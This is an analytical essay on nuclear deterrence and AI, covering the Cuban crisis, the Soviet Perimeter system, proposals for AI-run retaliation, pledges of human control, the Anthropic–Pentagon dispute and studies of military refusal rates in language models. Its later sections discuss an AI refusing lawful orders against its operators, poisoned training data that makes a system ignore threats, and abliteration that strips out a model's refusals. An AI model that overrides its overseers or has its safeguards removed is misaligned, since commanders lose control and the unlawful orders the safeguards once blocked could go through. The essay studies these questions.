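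Kennedy postponed the reprisal for the downed American plane. By nine that evening, according to the JFK Library's *Summary Record of the Ninth Meeting of the Executive Committee* (1962), he had decided to attack the missile sites only if the Soviets fired on American planes again the next day. Under the official record of the decision, Bundy's *NSC Executive Committee record of action, October 27*, the response also had to wait for replies from Khrushchev and from U Thant, the UN's acting secretary-general. Kennedy still saw a chance of a deal, and McNamara had warned that a reprisal would lead to an invasion of Cuba, a Soviet attack on the American missiles in Turkey, and a NATO attack on Soviet forces in the Black Sea, which he called "damned dangerous". Kennedy could wait because losing one plane did not weaken his ability to fight. If the missile had hit a bomber base, he would have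 had less reason to wait a day.

The belief that subordinates had acted alone did matter on the Soviet side, because there it was true and Khrushchev knew it. An aide recalled that he was seriously alarmed to learn that a middle-ranking commander had fired. Plokhy argues that fear of losing control became a key factor in his decision to accept Kennedy's offer. Khrushchev had other reasons as well, including the American nuclear alert and Kennedy's secret promise to remove the missiles from Turkey, so it is hard to say how much this fear mattered. He also had to worry about the American generals. *Dobrynin's Cable to the Soviet Foreign Ministry* (1962) reports that Robert Kennedy told the Soviet ambassador that night that the American military wanted to answer fire with fire.

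The rival's beliefs did not affect what happened aboard the Soviet submarine B-59. Vasili Arkhipov, a blocked stairway or the captain's own second thoughts may have stopped the launch of a nuclear torpedo, if one was ever close.

In the Manchurian crisis of 1931, rivals did believe that the Kwantung Army had acted without Tokyo's approval, and this belief helped the army. US Secretary of State Henry Stimson's patience made sense if Tokyo could regain control, but Tokyo could not, so his patience gave the army more time. If rivals excuse a government for what its disobedient officers do, that government also has a motive to claim falsely that its officers disobeyed.

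Rivals can judge a state's claim that an act was unauthorized partly by how the state treats the offenders. Japan promoted the Manchurian plotters and Yeltsin promoted his general, which suggests approval, at least after the fact. Malinovsky's rebuke that Grechko had been "too hasty" would hardly have convinced Washington that Grechko had disobeyed. Intercepted conversations are better evidence. When a Russian fighter released a missile near a British surveillance plane over the Black Sea in 2022, intercepts showed that the Russian ground controllers were shocked.

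### What carries over to AI, and what does not

The problem of vague orders applies almost unchanged to military AI. An AI with permission to fire "if attacked" has to decide what counts as an attack, as Savitsky did. An AI on a submarine or behind enemy jamming may also be no easier for its commanders to reach than B-59 was.

Time pressure carries over to AI in part. Grechko had five minutes, and an AI defending against missiles might have seconds. But an AI does not go without sleep or faint from carbon dioxide, and exhaustion contributed to every Soviet mistake in the Caribbean that day. Its speed, however, also removes the pauses in which others can step in. If Ketov's version is right, the few moments Savitsky lost on the stairs gave Arkhipov his chance to intervene.

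The fear of punishment or a ruined career has no close equivalent for an AI. Armies can discipline officers, and other officers learn from the example. That threat was weak in the cases above, since Grechko expected to answer for the shootdown and fired anyway. But these are the cases in which discipline failed, and there is no record of the many officers whom the fear of a court martial kept in line. An AI has to be restrained by its training beforehand, and nobody can be sure that this training will hold in a situation the AI has never met.

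Fear of death does not always restrain people in a crisis. Shumkov said he never meant to fire his nuclear torpedo "because we would go up with it if we did", but Savitsky, according to Orlov, was ready to die. Jackson was in little danger himself and was thinking about a wider war. An AI might be trained to care about a wider war, but it would not share its crew's stake in surviving one unless its developers somehow gave it that too.

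The largest difference between an officer and a military AI is that the AI could be running as thousands of copies. Kennedy tolerated the shootdown on condition that it did not happen again. Grechko, who ordered it, was one general, and after Moscow's telegram the others had reason to be careful. If copies of one AI had run every missile site in Cuba, and one had fired because a spy plane was about to escape with its photographs, the rest would probably have done the same when the next plane came. Moscow would have had to correct every copy by morning to prevent an American attack.

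Petrov said in later interviews that his colleagues were career soldiers, trained to obey, who would have passed the alarm on as real. By his account, the outcome depended on who was on duty. If copies of one AI had staffed every shift, they would all have made the same decision, right or wrong.

Some differences between AI and human officers favor AI. The report Khrushchev received did not even say who had ordered the shootdown, and the Soviet Union could not rerun the situation with its generals or change them all at once. If an AI had fired, engineers who had kept its records could put a copy through the same situation many times, estimate how often it fires, and then change every copy at once.

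### The crises missing from the record

All the nuclear crises available for study ended without nuclear war. Suppose there were four incidents like those of 1962 and 1983, each with a 1% chance of leading to nuclear war. The chance of avoiding war in all four would be about 96%. If each had a 30% chance of leading to war, the chance of avoiding it in all four would still be 24%. In either case, historians in a world that avoided war would find the same record. They can learn more about the risk by working out how close each incident came to war, which is why it matters whether Savitsky really gave the order. This problem does not affect Manchuria or Pristina, because many people would have survived to write about a failure there.

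Secrecy also distorts the record. The submarine commanders left the B-59 incident out of the report they drafted in December 1962, and the story did not become public until 1995. A refusal is easier to hide than a shootdown because it may leave no trace outside the unit where it happened. Accounts of known refusals often rest on one witness. *The Okinawa missiles of October* (Tovish, 2015) relays a former airman's claim that an American crew on Okinawa received an order to launch nuclear missiles during the Cuban crisis and that its officer did not carry it out. If true, this would be a clearer refusal than Petrov's, but other missile veterans have disputed the account in detail.

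Refusals were probably more common than the histories suggest, and rivals at the time knew of even fewer than the histories record. A state that did not know of its enemy's refusals had no reason to lower its estimate of r, the chance of retaliation. Cold War deterrence was therefore not tested against a rival with good reason to believe that the other side's forces would refuse to fire.

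## Automated retaliation from Perimeter to AI launch proposals

In the 1970s, Soviet planners worried more that nobody would be left alive to order a launch than that their officers would refuse the order. American missiles were becoming more accurate, and those on submarines could reach Moscow in far less than half an hour. In response, the Soviet Union developed Perimeter, a system meant to let a handful of officers launch the surviving missiles after an attack had killed the leadership. Western writers often call it "Dead Hand".

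### How Perimeter worked

The Soviet government kept Perimeter secret. Bruce Blair, the former launch officer, first described it to a wide audience in the New York Times in October 1993. The fullest accounts are *C3* (2003), by Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who had worked on nuclear communications, and *The Dead Hand* (2009), by the journalist David Hoffman, who interviewed Yarynich and other insiders. The two accounts agree on the main sequence.

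In peacetime the system could not launch anything. In a crisis the leadership, or the General Staff on its behalf, would switch it on, which amounted to conditional permission to retaliate. Sensors then monitored for the shaking, radiation and air pressure of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If they detected these, the system checked whether its communication links to the General Staff still worked. If the links kept working for a while and no more explosions followed, the system stood down, on the assumption that someone with the authority to retaliate had survived. The journalist Nicholas Thompson, who interviewed Yarynich for Wired in 2009, puts this wait at fifteen minutes to an hour.

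If the links were dead, authority passed to a few duty officers in a deep, hardened bunker, bypassing the normal chain of command. They could launch command rockets, which carried radio transmitters instead of warheads. As the rockets flew over the country, they would broadcast the launch order to every surviving missile. In November 1984 engineers tested this step by firing a command rocket, and its signal launched a heavy missile at the Baikonur test site. Perimeter went on duty in January 1985.

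It is less clear whether the Soviet Union ever came close to leaving out the officers. Viktor Surikov, a missile designer, told American interviewers in 1993 that engineers had designed a fully automatic version, which the General Staff turned down. Hoffman reports that planners considered such a machine and rejected it. These accounts are recollections from years later, and nobody has published the design documents. But several insiders agree that the deployed system kept people at the end of the launch sequence.

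Yarynich thought the officers in the Perimeter bunker might not fire. He asked Hoffman to imagine a young lieutenant colonel there, with the ground shaking and every communication line dead, who sees no point in destroying the other half of the world. Yarynich said he would not launch in that officer's place. So the state that went furthest towards automatic retaliation still depended on an officer's willingness to obey at the last step.

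Russian officers say Perimeter is still running. Sergei Karakaev, who commands Russia's missile forces, told a newspaper in 2011 that it was on combat duty. In 2018 Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of those forces, said it had been improved, but warned that few missiles might be left for it to launch after a first strike. Both men had an interest in making Americans believe it works, and no outsider has confirmed what it now consists of. Dmitry Medvedev, the former president, alluded to the "Dead Hand" in a post aimed at Donald Trump in July 2025, and Trump announced the next day that he was repositioning two nuclear submarines.

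Washington did not know about Perimeter in the 1980s, so the system did not raise r, the chance of retaliation as Washington saw it. Yarynich argued that Perimeter was valuable because a Soviet leader who received an ambiguous warning could switch it on and wait, knowing that his country would retaliate even if the warning proved true and he died. If he was right, the system lowered u, the chance of an unprovoked strike, by removing a reason to launch on a false alarm. His argument depends on how a frightened leader would have behaved, and there is no case to check it against.

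### What the Americans built instead

The United States had the same fear and dealt with it mainly through predelegation, which Dwight Eisenhower approved in the late 1950s. From February 1961 to July 1990, the Air Force also kept a plane code-named Looking Glass in the air at all times, with a general aboard who could take over the nuclear forces if the headquarters on the ground stopped responding.

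The United States had command rockets too. From 1967 to 1991, the Air Force kept the Emergency Rocket Communications System at Whiteman Air Force Base in Missouri, where several Minuteman missiles carried transmitters instead of warheads. A crew would record a launch order and fire the rocket, which would broadcast the recording to bombers, submarines and missile crews. The system only relayed orders that a person had given. It had no sensors and did not check whether the president was alive.

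An American commander with predelegated launch authority held it at all times and had to judge for himself whether the conditions for using it applied. By Yarynich's account, Perimeter's officers received launch authority only after the leadership had switched the system on and the system had detected nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the leadership. This made an unauthorized launch outside a crisis less likely, but it left the officers relying on sensors they could not check.

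Instructions written for people could also be rigid. Documents published by the National Security Archive in 2012 show that until October 1968, American plans called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared in an attack, even if only one had attacked. Lyndon Johnson's advisers considered this dangerous, and he approved a change that allowed a limited response. A commander who followed the old instructions would have acted as a crude automatic system would, though he could have hesitated.

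### The case for an American dead hand

The nuclear deterrence specialists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019) that the United States might need a system "based on artificial intelligence, with predetermined response decisions". It would detect an attack, decide on the response and direct the forces faster than people could. In *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (2024), they argued that Russian and Chinese weapons programmes had strengthened the case for such a system.

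Proposals for AI launch systems start from shrinking warning time. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to fly from Russia to the United States, and a missile from a submarine near the coast may take less than fifteen minutes. Hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles could leave a president with almost no time after detection. But short warning is a problem only for a state that has to respond before the enemy's missiles land. Such a response has to rely on warning data, which has been badly wrong in the past.

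On 9 November 1979, a training scenario got into the live computers of the American warning centre, and the screens showed a massive Soviet attack. In June 1980, a faulty 46-cent computer chip made the displayed number of incoming missiles fluctuate. Both times, officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found nothing and stood the forces down. If a convincing false alarm had a 5% chance of happening each year and a genuine surprise attack a 0.1% chance, about 98% of alarms would be false. These figures are assumed, but most alarms will be false unless surprise attacks are more common than false alarms. A machine that retaliates within seconds also removes the minutes officers used to check the warnings.

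Perimeter is much safer against false alarms than the American proposal. Neither the 1979 nor the 1980 alarm could have triggered it, because it required nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and then a loss of contact with the General Staff. A state that wants automatic retaliation only as insurance against the death of its leaders can set the same conditions, but it then gives up the speed that Lowther and McGiffin's proposal depends on.

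A state with survivable forces can also wait before retaliating. The United States keeps missile submarines at sea, and an attack on its silos and capital would not destroy them. If enough of the force can survive an attack, the president or a successor can take hours to decide. The strongest objection is that submarines may not stay hidden. Shanahan warns that if a rival could use AI to find submarines and mobile launchers reliably, states would lose confidence in their ability to retaliate and have more reason to strike first. No state is publicly known to have this ability. If one acquired it, the argument for a fast automatic response would be much stronger, but so would the argument for spending the money on hiding the forces better.

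The proposal also assumes that an enemy can kill the leadership before it gives an order, as the Soviets reasonably feared. But the United States already has a line of successors and airborne command posts to guard against this, and it could widen predelegation again if these seemed too weak. A computer is also vulnerable, because an enemy who knows it will retaliate will aim at it, its sensors and the links between them. The state will have to harden or duplicate them all, as it now does for its commanders.

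The last premise is that an attacker will not attack if retaliation is certain. In the earlier model, where B stands to gain G = 10 and to lose D = 100, raising r from 0.9 to 0.99 changes B's average result from an attack from −80 to −89. B holds back in both cases, so the increase does not deter any additional attack. If the automatic system also has a 0.5% chance each year of striking because of a false alarm, A has about a 14% chance of starting a nuclear war within thirty years.

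The result is different if B thinks it can destroy A's ability to respond. With r at 0.05, B would lose only 5 on average for a gain of 10, so it would attack. Automatic retaliation could then deter B, so it suits a weak nuclear state better than a strong one. North Korea's law of September 2022 requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately", under a plan decided in advance, if an attack endangers the command of its nuclear forces. The law does not make clear whether a machine or officers with standing orders would launch the strike. For the United States, with its submarines, r would have to be far lower than most analysts believe it is for a dead hand to be worth the risk.

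### A rule that cannot doubt, a model that can

Lowther and McGiffin's phrase about predetermined decisions leaves open how much judgement the AI would have. At one extreme, the system applies a rule the president chose, and AI only reads the sensors. At the other, a trained model assesses the whole situation and decides whether it is an attack that calls for a response.

A fixed rule cannot have goals of its own. In simplified form, Perimeter's rule had three conditions: permission, explosions and loss of communications. Each is either met or not, which gives eight combinations, and only one transfers launch authority to the bunker. Engineers can test all eight. They could still make mistakes in the sensors or wiring, but the rule would not develop an aversion to killing or a wish to keep running.

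The rule also takes no account of evidence that casts doubt on an attack. Suppose that during a crisis, after the leadership has switched the system on, terrorists explode one nuclear bomb in Moscow and destroy the General Staff's communications. All three conditions are met although no state has attacked. A person might wonder why there was only one explosion and why no radar had detected a missile. Stanislav Petrov reasoned this way in 1983 when his screen showed only five missiles. A capable AI model could presumably take such evidence into account too, and this is the best argument for using one.

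But a model that can reject a false alarm can also reject a real one. It might conclude, like Yarynich's imagined lieutenant colonel, that retaliation had become pointless, or mistake a real attack for an exercise. Its developers would have little to train it on, since nobody has records of a large nuclear attack. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) notes that, because of this lack of data, a system that does well in simulations may struggle in real operations. It adds that an enemy who tampers with the training data could make the system ignore particular threats, and that nobody might notice until a crisis. A system that follows a known rule can also be evaded, because an attacker could try to avoid meeting the rule's conditions, for example by leaving one line to the General Staff intact.

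An engineer could combine the two, so that a launch requires the rule to be satisfied and the model can only block it. Suppose the rule would wrongly call for a launch 1% of the time in some period, and the model catches nine in ten of these errors. The chance of a wrongful launch falls to 0.1%. If the model also wrongly blocks one genuine retaliation in ten, r falls from 0.9 to 0.81, which still deters B easily in the example above. A model with goals of its own could still block a retaliation, but it could not launch unless the rule's conditions were met. The design would not help a state whose retaliation B already doubts, and it would not make retaliation faster.

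### Pledges of human control

Governments have mostly promised not to automate nuclear launch decisions. Their promises differ in how much of the chain from warning to launch they cover, and the earliest do not mention AI. In a 2022 working paper for the United Nations, the United States, Britain and France promised to keep "human control and involvement" in every step critical to informing or carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons. Shanahan notes that the State Department's first draft of a declaration on military AI contained similar wording, and that the published version does not mention nuclear weapons.

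On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Chinese government's summary of the meeting repeated the point, according to the Vietnamese newspaper report *Mỹ và Trung Quốc tuyên bố nhất trí duy trì sự kiểm* (Báo Gia Lai). The statement is not binding and covers only the decision itself, so an AI could rank the president's options or label an incoming object as a missile without violating it. Russia is not a party to the statement, but Perimeter would probably not violate it either, since officers decide whether to launch.

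A fully automatic system is hard to classify because a president who switched one on could claim to have made the decision in advance. Congress came closer to ruling this out in section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal 2025, which Biden signed in December 2024. The section makes it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle of requiring "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. A machine that carried out a dead president's choice with nobody acting at the time would be hard to reconcile with that principle. But the section is a statement of policy, which a later Congress can change, and it leaves AI free to do much of the work before the decision. The current head of US Strategic Command said in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission because they help analyse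 large streams of data, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026).

On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). It demands that "human control and oversight is maintained" over nuclear command, control and communications systems, including any that use AI, until states have eliminated nuclear weapons. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish doctrines affirming that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the nine opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia,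 Britain and the United States. China, India and Pakistan abstained, so no nuclear-armed state voted for the resolution.

France, Britain and the United States voted against the resolution, although they had made a similar promise in 2022. Mennesson and Harjani report that the three objected that the text ignored the possible benefits of AI in nuclear command systems, while Russia thought the nuclear-armed states should discuss the matter among themselves first. Pakistan complained that the text overlooked differences in how these states run their command systems and how much they disclose about them. The votes suggest that these governments want to choose the wording of their own restrictions, but do not show that any of them plans to hand over launch authority. The resolution is not legally binding. India, which abstained, told a UN committee on 19 October 2026 that it supports the principle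 that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", as News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026) reports.

Trump and Xi made the broadest and vaguest promise when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC they had agreed that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). SI (super intelligence) is the administration's name for AI. Bessent also said AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" at a press conference, according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*.

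The Chinese account covers all AI but contains no specific promise about military operations. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), relying on the state news agency Xinhua, reports that Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions no specific limits on military systems either. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of the agreement in the written statements released after the talks, whereas both governments had put the nuclear pledge in writing in 2024.

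China may well accept the substance. In March 2026 its defence ministry said that all relevant weapon systems "must be put under human control", according to TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits*, though it was criticizing the United States. But nobody has defined the terms. Bessent did not explain which actions count as major or what it means for a human to be involved. Centrum.cz asks whether approving a whole operation would be enough or whether a commander would have to confirm each strike. Under the looser reading, a general who approved a campaign on Monday would satisfy the agreement even if an AI picked and hit every target until Friday. Neither government has published a way to check the other's compliance.

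Wider talks have not filled the gap. AP's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that a UN conference on autonomous weapons ended on about 20 November 2026 with a commitment to develop regulations by 2028, after Russian opposition weakened the text. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) adds that the United States also opposed stronger terms, and that the agreement does not settle whether any future rules would bind the states that sign them.

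## Retaliatory threats when the AI might refuse the order

If governments keep their pledges of human control, a person will take the last step in a nuclear launch and may refuse. Yarynich imagined a lieutenant colonel in that position and would not have launched in his place, because by then retaliating would have saved nobody. Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether a good or rational person could launch in such a case. The same question arises for a trained model that has learned human moral reasoning.

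### Kavka's paradox

*Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (Kavka, 1978) imagines a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by threatening to retaliate. The threat will very probably work if the nation means it, but a bluff will probably fail because the rival would learn of it through leaks or spies. The retaliation would do no more harm than the attack it is meant to prevent. But if the rival attacks anyway, the nation will have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate, since doing so would kill millions of innocent people.

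Kavka assumed that when a disaster is at stake, people should do whatever has the best expected results. He limited this to cases where doing otherwise would expose people to serious injustice, and where the best act carries at most a small risk of doing something inherently evil. Forming the intention to retaliate meets these conditions, because it will probably prevent the attack and so will probably never lead to killing. The nation is therefore right to intend something it would be wrong to do, which contradicts the common belief that it is wrong to intend what one knows to be wrong.

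Kavka argued that a rational and good person cannot form the intention to retaliate. Someone who rationally intends an act is disposed to do it because of their reasons for doing it, and this person already knows that the reasons against retaliating will be conclusive. They could only try to become a worse person who would retaliate, for example through a re-education programme. By the same argument, a vengeful nation whose threat works should not reform itself.

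### Gauthier's reply

The philosopher David Gauthier answered in a 1984 article that if it is rational to make a threat, it is also rational to carry it out. His argument concerns what is rational for the agent, while Kavka's concerns what is moral. It goes roughly like this:

1. It is rational to form an intention if forming it has the best expected results for the agent.
2. Intending to retaliate can have the best expected results, even counting the risk that the threat fails and the agent has to carry it out.
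3. So it can be rational to form the intention to retaliate.
4. If it is rational to form an intention, it is rational to act on it when the time comes.
5. So it can be rational to retaliate, even though retaliating then makes the agent worse off.

Suppose A would lose 100 if B attacked and another 10 if A retaliated. B has a 50% chance of attacking if A does not intend to retaliate and a 10% chance if A does. A's expected loss is 50 without the intention and 11 with it. On Gauthier's view, A should retaliate if B attacks, even though this adds to its loss, because the policy of retaliating was the best one available.

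Critics mostly reject the fourth premise. Once B has attacked, the threat can no longer bring any benefit, and retaliating only adds a loss of 10. The philosopher David Lewis admired Gauthier's paper but sided with Kavka in *Devil's Bargains* (1984). He thought it could be right to form the intention to retaliate and still wrong to carry it out. In *Retaliation Rationalized* (1991), MacIntosh describes Gauthier as challenging the central dogma that it is always rational to maximize one's own expected utility.

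Gauthier later gave up part of his position. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he held that a plan is worth carrying out only if the agent still expects to do better by carrying it out than if they had never adopted it. Keeping a promise to cooperate can meet this condition, but carrying out a failed nuclear threat cannot, because A would lose 110 by retaliating and would have lost only 100 if it had never made the threat. MacIntosh (2022) also reads the 1994 theory as covering assurances but not threats.

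### Britain's letters and Major Hering's question

Each new British prime minister writes identical letters by hand to the commanders of the country's four missile submarines, telling them what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. The letters stay in a safe on board, and officials destroy them unopened when the prime minister leaves office. The options reportedly include retaliating, not retaliating, letting the commander decide, and joining an ally's forces.

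James Callaghan, prime minister in the late 1970s, told the historian Peter Hennessy that he would have given the order if he had thought it necessary, but would never have forgiven himself. Denis Healey, who would have helped decide if Harold Wilson had been killed, said decades later that he would not have retaliated. A rival who had known this at the time might have lowered its estimate of r, the probability of retaliation, but Healey kept it to himself, so Britain's threat did not suffer.

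As leader of the British opposition in 2015, Jeremy Corbyn said that he would never use nuclear weapons, and the head of the armed forces said publicly that it would worry him if that view came to power. When an MP asked Prime Minister Theresa May in 2016 whether she would authorize a strike that could kill a hundred thousand innocent people, she said yes. She could still have told her submarine commanders not to retaliate. Those instructions were kept in safes aboard the submarines, so no rival could have found out without opening one.

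In 1973 Major Harold Hering, a decorated Vietnam War rescue pilot, was training to launch American nuclear missiles when he asked his instructors how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. Hering was willing to launch on a lawful order but wanted to know what checks ensured that an order was lawful. The Air Force took him off the course, told him he did not need to know, and eventually discharged him.

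American officers have a duty to disobey clearly unlawful orders, but a missile crew can check only whether a launch order is authentic. By removing Hering, the Air Force kept a more reliably obedient launch force but lost an officer who might have noticed an unlawful order.

### An AI that holds the threat

Kavka mentioned that a defender could delegate retaliation to people known to be eager to punish the offence or to machines programmed to respond automatically. A trained model is not quite either. It may refuse for the same reasons a good person would, but Kavka thought a good person would find it hard to become corrupt, whereas developers routinely retrain models and can change their values by doing so.

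Kavka also thought his paradoxical situations would be rare, because a defender can usually bluff. The British letters show how well one person can keep such a secret. An AI is worse at keeping one, because its engineers will have seen its test results, a rival may steal a copy, and a model trained to be honest may answer truthfully when asked whether it would launch. A state that entrusts its threat to an AI is therefore more likely to need one that would carry it out.

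An AI that would refuse to kill millions in retaliation could still be bad for humanity, because its refusal may make the first attack more likely. Suppose that a nuclear attack by B on A would kill 50 million people and that retaliation would kill 50 million more. If the chance of attack is 1% with an obedient AI, the expected toll is 1 million deaths. An AI that is certain to refuse halves the deaths from an attack, so it lowers the expected toll only if the chance of attack stays below 2%. If nobody suspects the refusal, the chance stays at 1% and the expected toll falls by half a million. If B knows about the refusal, the chance could easily exceed 2%.

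The paradox applies only to threats that a good agent would not carry out. In the island case, A threatened to destroy B's air bases. If few civilians lived nearby, a model with a strong aversion to killing innocent people could still obey an order to strike them.

### When the maker refuses

The state may also lose the use of an AI because its maker will not supply it on the state's terms. This was the main issue in the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, now officially the Department of War. In July 2025 the department gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, and that autumn it asked the company to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. According to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal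 autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, called these concerns understandable but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. The department also feared that lives could be lost if the model refused to cooperate during an operation, according to *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a summary by the law firm Steptoe.

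Anthropic rejected the demand on 26 February 2026. The next day President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and on 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk. The department then ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

Two courts have since reached different results under different laws. On 27 August, Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic manipulates how Claude works by training it to refuse certain tasks, even if with "noble intentions", as quoted in RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). The dissenting judge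 thought the law required a malicious motive. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

Katsas treats the company's restrictions and the model's refusals as one problem. The record did include refusals by Claude, and PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) mentions refused requests about threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material describing violence. Lin discussed refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and found that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. She also found that the two bans were purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically and could not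 see how the department used the model.

A commander may not care why a tool fails to do a lawful task, but the reason matters for deterrence. A maker's refusal comes early and in public, so the state can find another supplier or give the job to people, and by the time of a crisis B has little reason to lower r. If Claude were already running on the department's own computers, Anthropic could not stop a launch by objecting. Only a refusal trained into the model could do that, and the state might not discover it until it gave the order.

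### How often language models decline military requests

For *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) had US Army veterans write 221 questions that soldiers commonly ask and that a model might refuse as unsafe. They put these to 31 public models and three military ones, and used a second model to sort the suspected refusals. Among the public models, DeepSeek R1 refused 26% of the questions, Claude 4.5 Opus 45%, GPT 5.2 95% and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite 98%. A model that the researchers' own company had tuned for military use still refused 97%.

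The veterans picked questions that were likely to provoke refusals, so the rates are weak evidence of how often models would refuse in ordinary military work. The researchers also work for a company that builds military models, which gives them an interest in showing that general models refuse too much.

In *ARMOR 2025*, Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026) found almost no refusals. They asked 21 models 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, the rules of engagement and military ethics, and the highest refusal rate was 1.7%. They had reviewed the questions to remove violent content, which probably explains much of the difference. DeepSeek R1, the public model least likely to refuse the veterans' questions, refused questions in nine of their twelve categories.

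Models also refuse many requests that a lawful commander would want them to refuse. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes an experiment in which eight models received 322 prompts asking for help with violations of humanitarian law, such as advice on targeting civilians. Most refused more than 90% of the time, and the best more than 98%. The violations were obvious, though, and the paper expresses doubt that the models would refuse as reliably if someone disguised the request.

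None of these experiments measures r, because the models were answering questions, not controlling weapons or receiving authenticated orders. A model that will not explain how to make a bomb might still launch a missile if the order looked like a routine software command. Models have also often chosen to escalate in simulated nuclear crises, so a high refusal rate in a chat is weak evidence that a model would refuse in war.

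### How a rival would learn, and how sure it would need to be

B could start with the public version of A's model, but the military version may behave very differently. For example, FitzGerald and colleagues edited their military model and raised the share of the veterans' questions it answered from 3% to 70%. B would learn more by stealing the military version, or by watching how it behaves in smaller conflicts, where refusals might show up as delayed or cancelled strikes.

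The earlier model shows how sure B must be before it attacks. Suppose that B stands to gain 10, that u (the probability of an unprovoked strike) is zero, and that A would retaliate with probability 0.9 if its AI obeyed and would not retaliate if its AI refused.

| Damage D from retaliation | B attacks if r is below | How sure B must be that the AI would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (a few air bases) | 0.5 | 44% |
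| 100 | 0.1 | 89% |
| 1,000 (most of B's cities) | 0.01 | 99% |

B would find it hard to become that sure. Suppose it begins with a 10% suspicion that the AI would refuse, steals a copy and stages a launch order, and the copy refuses. Suppose also that a model that would refuse in war refuses such a test 95% of the time, while one that would obey in war refuses it 10% of the time, because it recognizes the test or because B has stolen an outdated copy. B should now be about 51% sure, which is enough to attack a state that threatens only B's air bases in retaliation, but far too little to risk a major nuclear strike. Repeating the test would not help much if B doubts that the copy is current.

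Refusal may reduce D rather than r. A model might agree to strike missile silos but refuse to strike cities, and B would then expect less damage from retaliation that was just as likely. If D fell from 1,000 to 20, deterrence could fail even if B were far less certain that the AI would refuse the remaining strikes.

### Removing refusals, keeping people or accepting doubt

FitzGerald and colleagues reduced refusals with a technique called abliteration, which finds the direction in which a model's internal activity differs between harmful and harmless requests, then edits the model so that it can no longer use that direction. Raising their military model's answer rate from 3% to 70% lowered its performance on other military tasks by about 2%, and raising the rate to 93% lowered performance by about 14%. They concluded that militaries should train models from the start without the data that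 leads them to refuse, while keeping safety behaviours that do not obstruct a mission.

A model that never refuses will also obey an order to massacre prisoners, or an order from a mutinous general. FitzGerald and colleagues checked whether abliteration damaged the model's skills, but not whether the model still refused unlawful requests. If refusals of lawful and unlawful orders depend on the same direction inside the model, removing the first would also weaken the second. A state could instead train its model to refuse only unlawful orders, but the model would have to identify those orders correctly. The best models in the test by Johns and colleagues chose the right answer about 95% of the time, on questions much more clear-cut than real orders.

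If people carry out the last step, someone a court can hold responsible still judges whether the order is lawful. This would also satisfy Anthropic's restriction on autonomous warfare and the nuclear pledges. Some of these people would refuse, as Healey said he would have, but they are unlikely to all refuse at once. The drawback is that launch orders must still reach them.

A state with a large, survivable nuclear force can also accept some doubt about whether its AI will obey. Lewis argued that such weapons deter by existing, because no sensible attacker would bet that their owner will not use them. The table supports him for high values of D, so the state would gain little deterrence by removing its model's refusals, and it would lose a possible check on unlawful orders. The argument is much weaker for limited threats and for threats made on behalf of an ally, where B may doubt the response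 even if the AI would obey. In those cases, a state has good reason to remove refusals triggered by ordinary military language while keeping the refusal to attack civilians.

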